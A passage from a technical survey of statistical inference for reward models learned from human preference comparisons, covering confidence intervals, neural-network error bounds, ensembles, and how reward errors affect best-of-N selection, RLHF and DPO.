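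In a recent survey of learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues describe valid inference with dependent, adaptively collected and heterogeneous comparisons as largely open. In another recent review, Fang and colleagues also describe the statistical foundations of many Bradley-Terry models with differing judges as largely open.

In simulations with five parameters and independent data, nominal 95% intervals covered the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, respectively. The intervals were wide, though. With 600 comparisons, they extended an average of 0.63 on either side of the estimate, while the largest true parameter was 0.5.

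Liu, Lu and Sun's interval for the difference between two rewards needs a correction. Both estimated rewards use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated, but Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. Suppose two weights have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1, and the responses have features (10, 1) and (10, 0). The reward difference depends only on the second weight, so its standard error is 0.1, while adding the variances gives 1.42. Calculating the variance from the feature difference, as in the clustering procedure described earlier, accounts for the correlation.

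All these intervals treat the features as known. If the developer fine-tuned the network on the same comparisons, the intervals omit the uncertainty in the features. If the features come from a pretrained model that the developer left unchanged, a linear reward may fit poorly, and the intervals then describe the pseudo-true reward.

### Error bounds for the whole reward function

Another approach allows the whole network to vary and bounds the average error of the rewards it computes. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with N comparisons the mean squared error of the rewards is at most of order

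N^(−β/(d + 2β)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the true reward function. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a network whose depth grows at a specified rate with N, and a finite set of responses in which no group is too rarely compared with the others.

With β = 2, halving this bound takes 128 times as many comparisons for ten inputs and about 10⁶¹⁷ times as many for 4,096 inputs. Such a bound can explain the success of reward models only if the true reward depends on far fewer dimensions than the embedding has, or is extremely smooth.

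Choosing good responses can be easier than estimating their rewards. Luo and colleagues measure regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. If the best response is clearly better than its rivals on nearly all prompts, the regret bound shrinks about as fast as the squared error. Otherwise the bound shrinks like the cube root of the squared error, so halving the bound with ten inputs takes about two million times as much data.

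Their experiments used ten inputs, 16,384 training comparisons and networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters. Regret decreased with network size and then increased for the largest networks, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result. A network with more parameters than comparisons can therefore still predict well, even though the formula for the parameters' variance is no longer valid.

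Sun and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks on fixed embeddings, without assuming that the set of responses is finite. In the basic case, their bound on the error in the win probabilities, measured by a capped Kullback-Leibler divergence, shrinks like n^(−β/(β + d)), up to logarithmic factors and the network's depth. The bound holds as long as the training loss gets close enough to its global minimum. An accurate win probability can still give an inaccurate reward difference, because the slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)). An error of 0.01 in the win probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the reward difference at p = 0.5, and of about 1 at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing responses with similar rewards.

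Neither theorem provides confidence intervals or covers dependent comparisons. If the number of comparisons per prompt is bounded, similar arguments should work with whole prompts as the independent units, but then the number of prompts replaces the number of comparisons in the bound.

### Intervals for average differences

A neural network can be too inaccurate to give a confidence interval for any single prompt but still accurate enough to give one for an average over many prompts. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much better one language model is than another on average over a domain, such as medical questions. It uses a neural network to estimate each language model's score, which depends on the prompt in an unknown way.

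Averaging the network's estimates would carry over its bias from early stopping and limited flexibility. The remedy is to add to each estimate the term

(y − p̂) / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where y is the outcome and p̂ the network's predicted win probability. This is one step toward the peak of the likelihood. In the early-stopping example, suppose 70 of the 100 judgments favor A and the fit stops at 0.68, for which p̂ = 0.663. The average correction is 0.037/0.223, or 0.16. It moves the estimate to 0.84, almost the maximum likelihood value of 0.85.

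When two language models have not been compared directly, Zhang and colleagues add up corrections along the chains of comparisons that connect them, weighting the chains by a random walk that favors comparisons with more Fisher information. The calculation is equivalent to finding the current in an electrical network in which each compared pair is a resistor. With three equally good models and L comparisons per pair, direct comparisons alone give a variance of 4/L for the estimated difference between two of them. Adding the indirect comparisons through the third model reduces the variance to 2.67/L.

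The analyst must train the network and compute the corrections on separate parts of the data, rotating the parts so that every comparison contributes. For a fixed set of language models, the network's mean squared error must also shrink faster than 1/√L. The bound of Luo and colleagues never guarantees this rate, because its exponent is always below 1/2, and the basic bound of Sun and colleagues guarantees it only if β exceeds d. The condition may hold in practice, but these theorems do not establish it for embeddings with thousands of dimensions.

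Zhang and colleagues assume that comparisons are independent. When each prompt has several judgments, a natural extension would be to keep those judgments in the same part of the data and cluster the corrected values by prompt. The correction doesn't help with a single new pair of responses, because it averages the residuals of many comparisons.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the analyst has to define which scores to estimate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the true log-odds of all pairs. Unlike the pseudo-true value of a Bradley-Terry fit, these scores do not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. For the annotators with two different slopes, the Bradley-Terry gap between A and B ranged from 0.54 to 1.31 depending on which pairs the developer compared. The new definition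 gives 1.05 in every case, if the analyst can estimate all three win probabilities.

The method also averages the log-odds over the two display orders, which cancels position bias. Unlike pooling the votes, this does not reduce the judge's apparent sensitivity.

### Ensembles and resampling

Developers often measure uncertainty by training several reward models and looking at how much they disagree. The meaning of this disagreement depends on what differs between the models. The likelihood of a logistic regression has a single peak, so training from different random starting points gives no disagreement, however few prompts there are. Only resampling whole prompts reveals the uncertainty that comes from having few of them, as in the earlier bootstrap example. Neural networks do disagree when only the random seed changes, but this reflects randomness in training, not the limited number of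 prompts.

Models that start from the same pretrained network may also share errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with variance 1. The average of five models has an error variance of 1.2, but an analyst who estimated it from the models' disagreement would get 0.2.

Resampling prompts and retraining the whole network each time would capture the variation due to prompts, but would require one training run per resample. Refitting only the last layer takes much less compute, but it again treats the features as known.

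Better uncertainty estimates do not always help developers choose which comparisons to collect. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several selection rules on 12 simulated control tasks. Its method did worse on average when it chose comparisons by disagreement than when it chose them at random, mainly because of very poor results on two tasks. The method is for a single annotator. The paper suggests that labels from a crowd may mix distinct preferences that its algorithms have difficulty capturing, and leaves that case to future work.

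### How reward errors reach the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. This favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. If 16 responses are equally good and their reward errors are independent and normal, the selected response's estimated reward is too high by 1.77 standard deviations on average.

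Liu, Lu and Sun propose choosing the response whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. For their linear model, they prove that the expected loss relative to the best candidate shrinks like 1/√n. The bound depends on how well the data cover the features of the best responses, not those of all possible responses.

This rule's choice can depend on where the features' zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose one feature has an estimated weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, and two responses have feature values of 1 and 3. Their estimated rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, but the lower ends of the 95% intervals are −0.09 and −0.26, so the rule picks the first. Subtracting 2 from the feature everywhere changes no reward difference or win probability, but the lower ends become −1.09 and −0.09, so the rule picks the second. Measuring every reward relative to a fixed reference response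 to the same prompt avoids this problem.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy, which is the language model that generates the responses. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy. The optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

An error of e in the reward difference between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(e/τ). With τ = 0.1, an error of 0.2 multiplies these odds by 7.4. Training also moves the policy toward responses that were rare in the comparison data, and the errors may be larger for those responses.

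A cautious version of the objective replaces the reward with r(x, y) − λs(x, y), where s measures uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. Calculating s as if the comparisons were independent can make the penalty too small. If the data are rankings of nine equally good responses, a penalty intended to be 1.96 standard errors is only 1.07. Tuning λ on validation data will compensate if s is too small by the same factor for every response, but not if the factor varies because the responses' prompts had rankings of different lengths.

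Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly by substituting τ·log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. This expression omits a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO therefore also maximizes an independence likelihood, with the same dependence between comparisons and the same singular H. But it provides no separate reward model whose uncertainty a developer could estimate and penalize before training the policy.

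Even a correctly calculated penalty covers only sampling error, so it protects least against a wrong model when the dataset is large.
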